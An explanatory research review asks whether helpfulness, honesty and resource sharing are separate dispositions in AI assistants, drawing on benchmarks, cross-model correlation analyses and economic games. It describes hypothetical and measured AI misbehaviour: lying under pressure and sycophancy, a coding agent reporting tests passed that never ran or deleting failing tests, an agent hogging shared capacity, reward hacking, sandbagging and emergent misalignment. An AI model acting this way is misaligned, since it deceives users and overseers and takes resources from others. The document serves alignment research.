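# Whether helpfulness, honesty and resource sharing vary separately in trained AI assistants

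## The three dispositions and what would show them to be separate

An AI assistant starts as a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many assistants now also work as agents, repeatedly reading files, calling tools and acting on the results while a person checks on them only occasionally. Developers want these systems to help their users and be honest with them. An agent that works alongside other agents also has to decide how much of a shared resource to take, often when no one has brought up the issue.

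Helpfulness, honesty and resource sharing are dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations. It is not settled whether training can change one of them without changing the other two. This matters to developers because training an assistant not to lie might also make it less useful, and training it to be more helpful might also make it more or less considerate of third parties.

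Helpfulness here means advancing the goal of the person or agent who asks. Honesty means not asserting what the model represents as false, and not misleading in other ways. Resource sharing means giving up something of value, or not taking it, so that others can have it.

### One request and three ways to fail it

Suppose a small software firm runs several coding agents on one account with a model provider, which is an ordinary setup. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes the standard tier of such services as shared capacity whose speed varies with load. *HiveMind* (2026), which applies operating-system scheduling methods to agents, estimates that a single coding session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over dozens of calls to the model. If a call fails midway, the agent typically cannot recover the session. So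 if one agent floods the account with calls, the other agents lose work.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix five bugs by the end of the day, and the agent is able to fix them all. If it fixes only two, reports exactly that, and leaves plenty of capacity for everyone else, it is unhelpful but still honest and fair with shared resources. If it fixes all five within its fair share of the account's capacity, but reports that the full test suite passed when it never ran the suite, it is dishonest. If it fixes all five and reports its work truthfully, but launches forty calls at once despite instructions warning that this will stall two colleagues' agents, it fails to share resources.

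The cases overlap slightly. The employee presumably wanted a true report, so the false one is also unhelpful. When the agent waits its turn, it mostly gives up its user's time. Unlike a person who shares their own things, an assistant often shares what belongs to the person it works for, like a purchasing agent who lets a rival firm have half the stock. Resource sharing can therefore conflict directly with helpfulness. Economic games, in which players divide money or points, avoid this conflict by assigning the model its own payoff.

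### Being wrong, lying and keeping quiet

Honesty is the easiest of the three to mismeasure, because tests with right and wrong answers can look like tests of honesty but usually measure accuracy. An answer is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" is inaccurate but honest. If it represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" to please a user, it is lying. If it represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Canberra" in order to deceive, it is dishonest even though the answer is accurate.

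*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying separately from inaccuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a proposition whose answer is known with a "pressure prompt", a realistic request, such as one for a press statement, that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model is lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and inaccurate if the belief differs from the true answer. When the model has no stable belief to contradict, the researchers record the case separately.

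Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training computing power and accuracy was 0.87, while the correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60 (1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly, −1 that one reverses the other). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate or honest current systems are, but nothing in them suggests that more knowledgeable models lie less.

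Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, and they do not count evasion as lying. A model that evaded every awkward question would get a perfect score, so training that only made a model more evasive would appear to make it more honest. They also deliberately exclude lies of omission from the benchmark.

Withholding information can be honest or dishonest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an assistant told not to disclose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Answering "I don't know" would be untrue, but "I can't say" keeps the prompt secret without deceiving anyone. Under the definition used here, open refusal is honest, but a coding agent is dishonest if it reports "all tests now pass" without mentioning that it deleted the failing ones.

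Each disposition also needs to be separated from the matching ability, a distinction Ren and colleagues describe as one between propensities and capabilities. If an agent fixes only two of five bugs because it can't fix the other three, the result is not evidence about its willingness to help. The same problem arises in a test of sharing when an agent drains a shared account but has no way to see the other agents. Such a test should therefore first check that the model can work out what its choice leaves for the others. Otherwise, stronger models may look more generous only because they are better able to work this out.

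Nor does a single scene reveal a disposition. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), which borrows from personality research, writes behaviour as

*Y* = τ + *s*(*X*) + ε,

where τ is a stable level, *s*(*X*) the response to the situation *X*, and ε noise. The part that depends on the situation is large in people: the paper cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which about 72 to 74 percent of the variance in trait expression lay within persons. Language models vary too. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) points to findings that the same personality instructions produce quite different behaviour from one context to another. An assistant that lies in a mock press statement and tells the truth in a medical chat has some average level of honesty, but nobody can read that level off either scene alone.

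### Helping, sharing and informing

Developmental psychologists have studied a version of this question in children and apes. *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2009) divides altruistic behaviour into helping others reach their goals, sharing valuable goods, and informing others of what they need or want to know. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that "altruism is not a single trait or phenomenon".

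Their evidence for helping comes from experiments in which an adult drops a pen and reaches for it, and infants of 14 to 18 months return it. A control condition, in which the adult throws the pen down on purpose, rules out the explanation that infants just like fetching things. Chimpanzees also fetch out-of-reach objects, and they release a chain holding a door shut more often when a groupmate is trying to get through that door than when the groupmate is absent or trying a different one.

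Chimpanzees and human children differ in sharing. In one set-up, the subject pulls either a rope that brings food to itself and a neighbour or a rope that brings food to itself alone. The subject gives up nothing by feeding the neighbour, yet chimpanzees and 18-month-old children chose at random. By 25 months, children more often chose the rope that fed both, but only when the adult next to them had said she wanted the food. The two species also differ in informing. Children of 12 months point out an object that an adult is searching for and stop once she has it, whereas chimpanzees that point for humans are nearly always trying to get something for themselves.

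Warneken and Tomasello caution that chimpanzees may do poorly at sharing partly because they don't notice the need. Someone struggling to reach a pen makes the need obvious, but a neighbour without food may not. This is again the problem of telling unwillingness from inability, and it is harder with chimpanzees because researchers can't question them.

Their division carries over to AI assistants only in part, because informing differs from honesty. Informing means volunteering something useful, while honesty, as used here, restricts what a speaker may assert or imply. A chimpanzee that never points out a hidden object has not deceived anyone. Likewise, an assistant could answer each question truthfully and volunteer nothing, or offer many useful facts and include one deliberate falsehood. Much of what psychologists call informing would count as helpfulness in an assistant, or as sharing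 where the information is scarce and valuable.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed a different trio, helpful, honest and harmless, which became common among AI developers. By the standards above, their definition of honesty is a mixture. At the most basic level, the assistant should give accurate information with calibrated confidence (claims made with 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time), but it should also avoid deceiving people.

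Askell and colleagues then argued that honesty is reducible to the other two. People value honesty, so an assistant that served their interests completely would be honest. They still listed it separately for practical purposes, because they considered it important and distinct enough to deserve its own attention. The reduction applies only to a perfectly aligned assistant. In real training, a model may become a little more helpful and much less honest.

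They considered a fourth item, "handleable", meaning responsive to human feedback and instructions. They did not consider sharing, and came closest to it in remarking that helping one person can mean harming another, as with a request for a bomb. Harmlessness, read widely, could perhaps cover the agent that floods the firm's account, but nothing in the scheme would prompt a developer to test for that. Honesty also lagged in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a follow-up that trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, described its progress on honesty as "just scratching the surface". Later lists are longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) work with fifteen traits and score truthfulness and fairness separately, although applying fair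 standards to other people is quite different from leaving a resource for them.

### Where training could join the dispositions or part them

Developers usually train an assistant in stages, including pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of books, code and web pages. To continue a story well, it has to track whether a character is kind, lying or trying to take someone's job. Traits may well occur together in such text, with truthful characters more generous than liars on average. This is a guess, and stories also contain flattering servants and honest misers. Pretraining could therefore produce a strong or weak link between honesty and generosity in the model.

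The next stage is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, which often begins with imitation of example conversations. A good example is normally both helpful and honest, so imitation does little to separate the two. A conversation between one user and one assistant usually involves no third party, so anything it teaches about sharing is indirect.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The dispositions can separate quite easily here because the score reflects only what the grader can see and likes. Graders who enjoy agreement will reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. A score for finished tasks will favour the agent that takes all the capacity. A developer can counteract these effects by including honesty or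 consideration for others in the score.

Researchers disagree about how much these later stages change a model. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that later training mostly draws out what is already there, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new skill from scratch. If later training only draws out what is already there, any dispositions that pretraining bundled together should stay bundled. But enough RL might separate them.

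### A character or a collection of habits

The persona account is the hypothesis that training selects a character for the model, so the model's traits tend to change together. Marks and colleagues ask of every training example what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show.

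This account fits an early observation by Askell and colleagues, who used a prompt of 14 invented conversations to turn a plain language model into an assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. The account also offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. A programmer who adds security holes without being asked is probably malicious. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is not evidence of malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that assistants fine-tuned on stories absorb traits from human characters they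 resemble. One of the traits it tests is a habit of giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted.

The account predicts that training which changes an assistant's helpfulness, honesty or sharing will also affect the others. If an assistant is trained to say "I don't know" about a system prompt it can read, Marks and colleagues expect its character to become more willing to lie elsewhere. By the same reasoning, it might also treat other agents differently, if the liars in its pretraining text also tend to take more than their share. Jagadeesh and colleagues start from the related idea that a model's good behaviour depends more on broad traits than on responses to single tasks. They predict that scores on quite different alignment tests should correlate positively across models.

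The account is hard to test because it can accommodate contrary results. If honesty training left sharing unchanged, a defender could reply that honest characters in the training text are no more generous than others. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) helps by splitting the idea into three hypotheses of different strength. The first is that a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading and writing) contain single directions that each shape one trait across most contexts. The second is that a character is a combination of positions along many such directions. The third is that some combinations are stable, so that a model pushed partway towards one tends to settle into the whole profile. Separate directions by themselves would let honesty change alone, so only the third hypothesis gives a firm reason to expect that it cannot.

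On the rival view, training instils separate habits that spread to situations resembling the training data and weaken as the resemblance decreases. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the best quantitative case for this view. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the planned training data. After the fine-tuning, prompts nearer the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance from medical advice to computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average. A model that was only instructed to play an evil character showed no such decline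 with distance, which Li and colleagues take to refute the persona reading.

That goes somewhat too far. A character could appear more readily in contexts similar to those where the model acquired it, and a score for overall evil cannot show whether lying and taking resources changed together or separately. But the result does suggest that test format could distort comparisons between the three dispositions. Tests of helpfulness and honesty mostly look like chat, while tests of sharing tend to look like games or agents working with tools. If habits spread more easily between similar contexts, honesty training done in chat will affect helpfulness sooner than sharing simply because of the format, and the difference will look like a fact about character. A fair comparison would test all three in the same format.

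### Three interventions and three measures

The easiest way to test these accounts is to measure two dispositions in many released models and see whether models high on one are high on the other. A positive correlation is weak evidence of a common cause inside the model, because a developer who works hard on honesty probably works hard on helpfulness too, and the two would rise together even if each were trained separately. A dissociation, meaning a change in one disposition without a matching change in another, is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention.

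Imagine three versions of one model, trained for helpfulness, for honesty and for sharing. Each faces a compute-matched baseline, a comparison model that receives the same amount of training without the intervention under study. The cells below hold the change in test score against that baseline, in points out of 100. All the numbers are invented. First, suppose that a single common factor, general good character perhaps, drives everything:

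| Training aimed at | Helpfulness test | Honesty test | Sharing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +20 | +16 | +8 |
| Honesty | +10 | +8 | +4 |
| Sharing | +15 | +12 | +6 |

Each cell is a product, *a* × *b*, where *a* is how far the training moves the factor (20, 10 and 15) and *b* is how strongly the test responds to it (1, 0.8 and 0.4). Every row therefore has the same proportions, 5 : 4 : 2. The label on the training hardly matters: even the honesty training shows up most on the helpfulness test. With three separate dispositions, the same trainings and tests might give this instead:

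| Training aimed at | Helpfulness test | Honesty test | Sharing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Sharing | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Real results would fall somewhere between, and some cells might be negative. If helpfulness training lowered honesty, the two would be distinct but not independent.

If there is a common factor, as before, but the sharing test is so easy that nearly every model passes, *b* might drop from 0.4 to 0.02. The top row would then be +20, +16, +0.4. A researcher who ran only that row would see large gains in helpfulness and honesty and almost none in sharing, and might well conclude that sharing is separate, even though only the test has changed. Running the bottom row would reveal the mistake, because training aimed at sharing barely raises scores on that test either.

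A zero result can also come from weak training. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives a description of someone's appetite for risk and then chooses the colour of a phone case. Stable colour choices alone don't establish precise control, because a model that ignored the description would produce them too. The researcher also has to show that the model's choices about risk changed.

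Strength of training matters even when the target moves. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed a line,

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained),

in which Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly slid models along the same line: less spread, because they had learned less. Changing which layers of the network the training could alter did something different. For unsafe answers learned on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For sycophancy the choice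 of layers made hardly any difference. These lines follow one trait from topic to topic, so they do not bear directly on the cells off the diagonal. The method would carry over, though. Two interventions should meet at the same gain on their own target before anyone compares their side effects.

The pattern that holds up best against these worries is a double dissociation, in which one intervention moves only the first disposition and another moves only the second. A common factor of the kind in the first table cannot produce this pattern. If helpfulness training moves the factor but leaves the honesty score unchanged, then *b* for the honesty test must be zero, and no training that works through the factor could move that test. The argument also works without the multiplication, provided that neither score ever falls when the factor rises and that both interventions raise their own target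 from the same starting point. Helpfulness training raises the helpfulness score and honesty training does not, so helpfulness training must have raised the factor more. By the same reasoning, the honesty scores imply that honesty training raised it more, which is a contradiction. In practice, "unchanged" means that any change was too small to detect, so the margin of error must be small compared with the gains on the diagonal.

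The chimpanzee evidence meets half of this standard. Chimpanzees help without sharing, but Warneken and Tomasello report no species that shares without helping. A single altruistic tendency could explain this difference if it were strong enough to make chimpanzees do favours that take little effort, but too weak to make them give up food.

Combining the scores for helpfulness, honesty and sharing would hide whether they vary separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can have markedly different scores on individual behaviours. No published study appears to train an assistant separately for helpfulness, honesty and sharing and measure all three after each kind of training. Researchers have mostly trained for only one of the three, often without measuring all of them afterwards.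 If such a study finds no change in a disposition, that result means little without separate evidence that the test can detect a change.

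## Correlations between alignment scores across released models

Researchers can test the dozens of assistants that companies have already released without training anything. In June 2026, before a training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested their prediction that scores on different alignment tests rise together across models. They collected scores for 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as its developers and users would want. The topics include deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy, harmful requests, health advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

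### Thirteen models and 33 evaluations

Since the evaluations use different scales, the researchers compared rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

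Jagadeesh and colleagues oriented every score so that higher meant better behaviour. They then averaged ρ over all pairs of evaluations (more than 500) and got 0.107.

They used a permutation test to find what average correlation chance alone would produce. For each evaluation separately, they shuffled the 13 scores among the models, which destroys any link between evaluations, and recomputed the average. They did this 10,000 times, and 95 percent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The real average is small but well outside that range.

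They also ran a principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. If all the evaluations measured the same thing, this component would account for nearly all the variance. It accounted for 28.2 percent, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent in shuffled data. The shuffled figures are this high because 13 models can differ in at most 12 independent directions, and the first component always accounts for more than an equal share of the variance.

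Jagadeesh and colleagues take these results as support for their view that good behaviour depends on broad traits. They tested this further by leaving out one evaluation at a time, computing the first component from the rest, and using it to predict how the models would rank on the one left out. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.288 on average, where chance would give between −0.098 and 0.097. So these models' scores seem to have something in common across evaluations.

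Still, the first component leaves almost 72 percent of the variance unexplained. When two evaluations have the average correlation, the models' ranking on one accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance in their ranking on the other. Someone choosing between these models by their deception scores would usually learn very little about their reward hacking.

### Which scores rise together

Some pairs of evaluations correlated more strongly than the average. AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should be uncertain, correlated strongly with an internal OpenAI evaluation of how models handle missing information. Two measures of sycophancy, one written at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, also correlated with each other. But EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks did not correlate, although both are supposed to measure reward hacking.

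Several of the evaluations most associated with the first component concern honesty, including DeceptionBench, a separate internal deception test, and a test of whether models claim real-world experience. The others include Factuality, which measures accuracy rather than honesty, and HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians and is the closest of these evaluations to a helpfulness test. This suggests that helpful and honest behaviour rise together, but the evidence is weak because a good answer to a clinician also has to be accurate, and that overlap may explain part of the correlation.

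MASK, the benchmark that separates lying from inaccuracy, was not part of this analysis. Jagadeesh and colleagues used it only elsewhere in their paper.

The 33 evaluations were joined by a composite score from the researchers' own trait suite. To build the suite, they had a language model write realistic conversations, each designed to test one trait in one domain, such as truthfulness in medicine, and paired each conversation with criteria for a good response. The suite covers seven of their fifteen traits:

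- truthfulness
- metacognitive transparency, or making assumptions and uncertainty visible
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and oversight
- downside-aware planning
- power-asymmetry awareness
- anti-hierarchy governance, or resisting decisions based on prestige or dominance
- universalizable fairness

The traits closest to plain helpfulness, such as "dense usefulness", are among the eight that the suite leaves out.

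The composite's correlation with the other evaluations averaged 0.25. The highest of about thirty correlations were 0.85 with internal factuality, 0.84 with DeceptionBench and 0.76 with an evaluation of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour. With 13 models and thirty unrelated evaluations, the largest correlation would typically be nearly 0.6 by chance. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reported values, but they probably overestimate the true correlations.

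Correlations for single traits come from a still larger pool. Metacognitive transparency best matched factuality (0.93), and downside-aware planning best matched DeceptionBench (0.91). Truthfulness was not the best match for either, which is odd if each trait score measures what its name suggests. A correlation between truthfulness and fairness across released models would be more direct evidence on whether the dispositions are separate, but the analysis combines all seven traits into a single score.

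### Successive models from one company

All 13 models come from OpenAI, and many are successors to others in the set. Scores on the trait suite rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, so separate improvements in training between releases could have raised many scores together.

Weak correlations with release order would be enough to produce the observed average of 0.107. If two evaluations are linked only through release order, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with release order. Two evaluations would therefore correlate at 0.107 if each correlated with release order at about 0.33.

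The permutation test does not control for release date. Shuffling breaks each score's link to release date along with every other link, so the test can show that the evaluations are related but not what causes the relationship.

To control for one form of general progress, Jagadeesh and colleagues averaged each model's standardised results on three capability tests (graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering) and removed the part of every alignment score that this average could predict. The mean correlation fell to 0.063, still above chance, and the leave-one-out correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.165. The first component's share hardly changed, at 28.8 percent. But that share doesn't reflect direction, because an evaluation on which otherwise well-behaved models do badly can add to it as much as one on which they do well. The mean correlation better shows whether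 good behaviours go together, and its fall suggests that general progress accounted for a good part of the link.

The correction for capability could be too weak, because newer models differ from older ones in more than mathematics and coding, for instance in the rules they were trained to follow, and three capability tests won't measure those differences. It could also be too strong. If some improvement in training makes models both more capable and better behaved in general, subtracting capability removes part of the shared disposition the researchers were looking for.

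As models improve, their scores on different behaviours can also move in opposite directions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects reported trends with model size and finds that they differ by behaviour. In some studies larger models are more sycophantic, while in others they are better calibrated. In one family of vision-language models, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters cut the rate at which models relied on language shortcuts from 27.5 to 4.7 percent, but raised visual sycophancy from 72.4 to 95.3 percent. Pooling models of different sizes and generations could therefore hide a link between two dispositions as well as create one.

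Models from the same company also tend to be similar, so they provide fewer independent observations than a simple count of models would imply. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' answers to moral survey questions and found clear clustering by provider, with OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo forming an especially distinct group. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation, writing that their results are evidence of shared structure within their set of OpenAI models specifically.

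### What noisy scores hide

Measurement noise usually works in the other direction, making correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a test is the share of variance in its scores that reflects stable differences between models rather than noise. If the noise in two tests is independent, then

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If helpfulness and honesty truly correlate at 0.6, and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27. With 13 models, a single rank correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a researcher could easily mistake a strong link for no link.

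Reliabilities this low occur in practice. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated samples of model behaviour on five traits, including caution and deference. The resulting model-level scores had reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62, with a mean of about 0.44.

If the evaluations in the OpenAI analysis were that noisy, a mean correlation of 0.107 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.24. Noise could therefore explain why the correlation looks so weak, but it could mask a strong general factor only if the evaluations were much less reliable than that. The OpenAI evaluations may well be less noisy than ratings by a few dozen people, and then the correction would be smaller.

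Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If noise adds a variance of 1 to a test's scores, the test has a reliability of 4/5, or 0.8, among very different models whose true scores have a variance of 4, but only 1/2, or 0.5, among similar models whose true scores have a variance of 1. Correlations are therefore hard to detect in a set of 13 related models, and a more varied set might give quite different results.

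### Twenty-four models from nine developers

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The scenarios put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Across models, scores on the 37 behaviours had a mean correlation of 0.54, and 95.3 percent of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2 percent of the variance and the second only 7.8 percent. Petrova and Burden compare this result to the general factor in intelligence research.

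At face value, this is much better evidence for a single good character than the OpenAI analysis provides. The wider range of models probably explains some of the difference. Their average scores ran from 2.92 to 4.66 on a five-point scale, and a test can rank models that far apart quite reliably.

But the design also makes behaviours look more alike. One language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every scenario, and the rubric for the top score describes a response as "appropriate and helpful" whatever behaviour is being tested. If the grader generally favours a model's style, that model's scores for honesty, safety and every other behaviour will rise together. The attenuation formula assumes independent errors, but shared errors like these can raise a correlation instead of lowering it.

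Petrova and Burden checked the grader against people on 50 scenarios, and the overall scores agreed well (*r* = 0.84). But the grader and the human majority agreed much less on which specific failures were present, scoring only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters more here than it would for a leaderboard, because a grader can correctly rate a response as bad without reliably identifying whether the problem was dishonesty or unhelpfulness.

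Scores also differed by developer. Anthropic's three models took three of the top four places, and Mistral's three took the bottom three. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Petrova and Burden think this gap probably reflects greater investment in alignment training at the large laboratories. They acknowledge that the general factor could be an artefact of developers applying similar training across many objectives. If so, the 24 models are closer to nine data points, and the correlation reflects company budgets at least as much as how dispositions are organised inside a model.

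Alignment was again related to capability. For the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, that score correlated at 0.72 with the general alignment factor, so the two share about 52 percent of their variance. For comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models on ten capability benchmarks. Alignment scores look less unified than capability scores in both analyses, though the percentages are only roughly comparable because the numbers of models and tests differ.

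Some behaviours correlated only weakly with the general factor. Petrova and Burden class sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) under honesty, but its loading, or correlation with the factor, was just 0.23, compared with 0.96 for strategic deception. The sandbagging test was probably too easy, since nearly every model scored close to the maximum, but the low loading could also mean that honesty has separate parts. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.11, but that is too close to zero to mean much with 24 models.

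### Tests that share a name and tests that share a format

The disagreement between EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks is fairly typical. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, tests of different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as tests of the same concept.

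This makes a low average correlation harder to interpret. If scores on two honesty tests don't agree, a weak correlation between one of them and a helpfulness test is poor evidence that honesty and helpfulness are separate. The tests may use different definitions of honesty, and Desai and colleagues note that both could be legitimate.

Benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks with the same concept. Desai and colleagues draw on a design that psychologists have used since 1959, in which researchers measure every trait by every method. For helpfulness and honesty, this would mean testing each in both a chat and an agent task. Two honesty scores from different formats should then agree better than an honesty score and a helpfulness score from the same format. If they don't, the scores depend more on the format than on the trait.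 Desai and colleagues also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole model families, which avoids treating closely related models as independent evidence. Neither the OpenAI analysis nor *Pressure Reveals Character* takes both precautions.

A large general factor in models' questionnaire answers can partly reflect things other than helpfulness, honesty or generosity, though questionnaires seem to be an easy way to get more data because a researcher can ask any model to describe itself. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that the first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance. That component partly reflected how readily models claimed inner experiences and how far they gave socially desirable answers.

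Models' self-descriptions also predict their behaviour poorly. Contreras wrote a questionnaire specifically for language models and found five consistent factors, but the average correlation between a model's self-description and human ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. Correcting for unreliable ratings left four of the five correlations near zero, so noise isn't the main explanation. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that self-reported traits predicted performance on honesty and sycophancy tasks only rarely and inconsistently. Correlations between questionnaire scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the dispositions vary together.

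### Fairness in conversation is not sharing

None of these analyses measures resource sharing. The nearest score in the OpenAI trait suite is universalizable fairness, which measures whether a model applies standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A model can score well by giving even-handed advice about a promotion or a border dispute, where it has nothing of its own to give up. Power-asymmetry awareness, which concerns protecting the weaker party, has the same limitation.

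Two other tests come a little closer to measuring resource sharing. Machiavelli, one of the 33 evaluations, places a model in text-adventure games where it can gain reward through harmful behaviour. Petrova and Burden include appropriate coordination between agents among their 37 behaviours. But a model can avoid harming others without leaving them part of the reward, and agents can coordinate smoothly on a plan that gives one of them nearly everything.

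A high correlation between honesty and conversational fairness would therefore not show whether honesty also correlates with resource sharing. The coding agent from the software firm could sincerely advise anyone who asked to split the account's capacity equally, while using most of it for its own task.

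## Giving and cooperation in economic games

In economic games, a player who shares gives up a known number of points, so sharing is easier to measure there than in a model's advice about a fair promotion. Experimental economists have run such games with people for decades. To run one with a language model, a researcher only has to explain the rules in a prompt and ask for a move. The model can't spend the points, so the results show how it acts when a prompt assigns it a payoff. An agent drawing on a real account might act differently.

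### Three games and their payoffs

In the dictator game, one player receives points and decides how many to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cares only about points keeps them all. The recipient cannot reward or punish the giver, so neither fear nor strategy explains a gift.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors each get fewer points than two cooperators.

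The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Each of *N* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m*, a number between 1 and *N*, and divides it equally, whoever paid in:

payoff = *e* − *c* + *m* × (sum of all contributions) / *N*

Suppose four players have 20 points each and *m* is 1.6. Ana and Ben contribute all 20, Cleo contributes 10, and Dan contributes nothing. The pot of 50 grows to 80 and is split equally, so each player receives 20. Ana and Ben finish with 20 points, Cleo with 30 and Dan with 40. If all four had contributed everything, each would have finished with 32, and if nobody had contributed, each would have kept 20. A player who contributes a point gives up 1 point and gets back only 1.6/4 = 0.4, so each player does better by keeping it, even though contributing it would gain the group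 0.6.

Researchers often repeat these games with the same players. A selfish player may then cooperate in one round so that the other player cooperates in later rounds. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than a gift in the dictator game or cooperation in a round that both players know is the last.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds in advance. The prompt also labelled the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the models' choices.

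The models differed little in games that reward matching the other player's choice. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, which reflects how many steps of reasoning a model does about other players' choices. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

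This contrast helps separate disposition from ability. If the uncooperative models had misunderstood the rules, they should have done badly in the other games too, but none did very badly. GPT-5 Nano seems to defect even though it can work out how its choice affects the other player.

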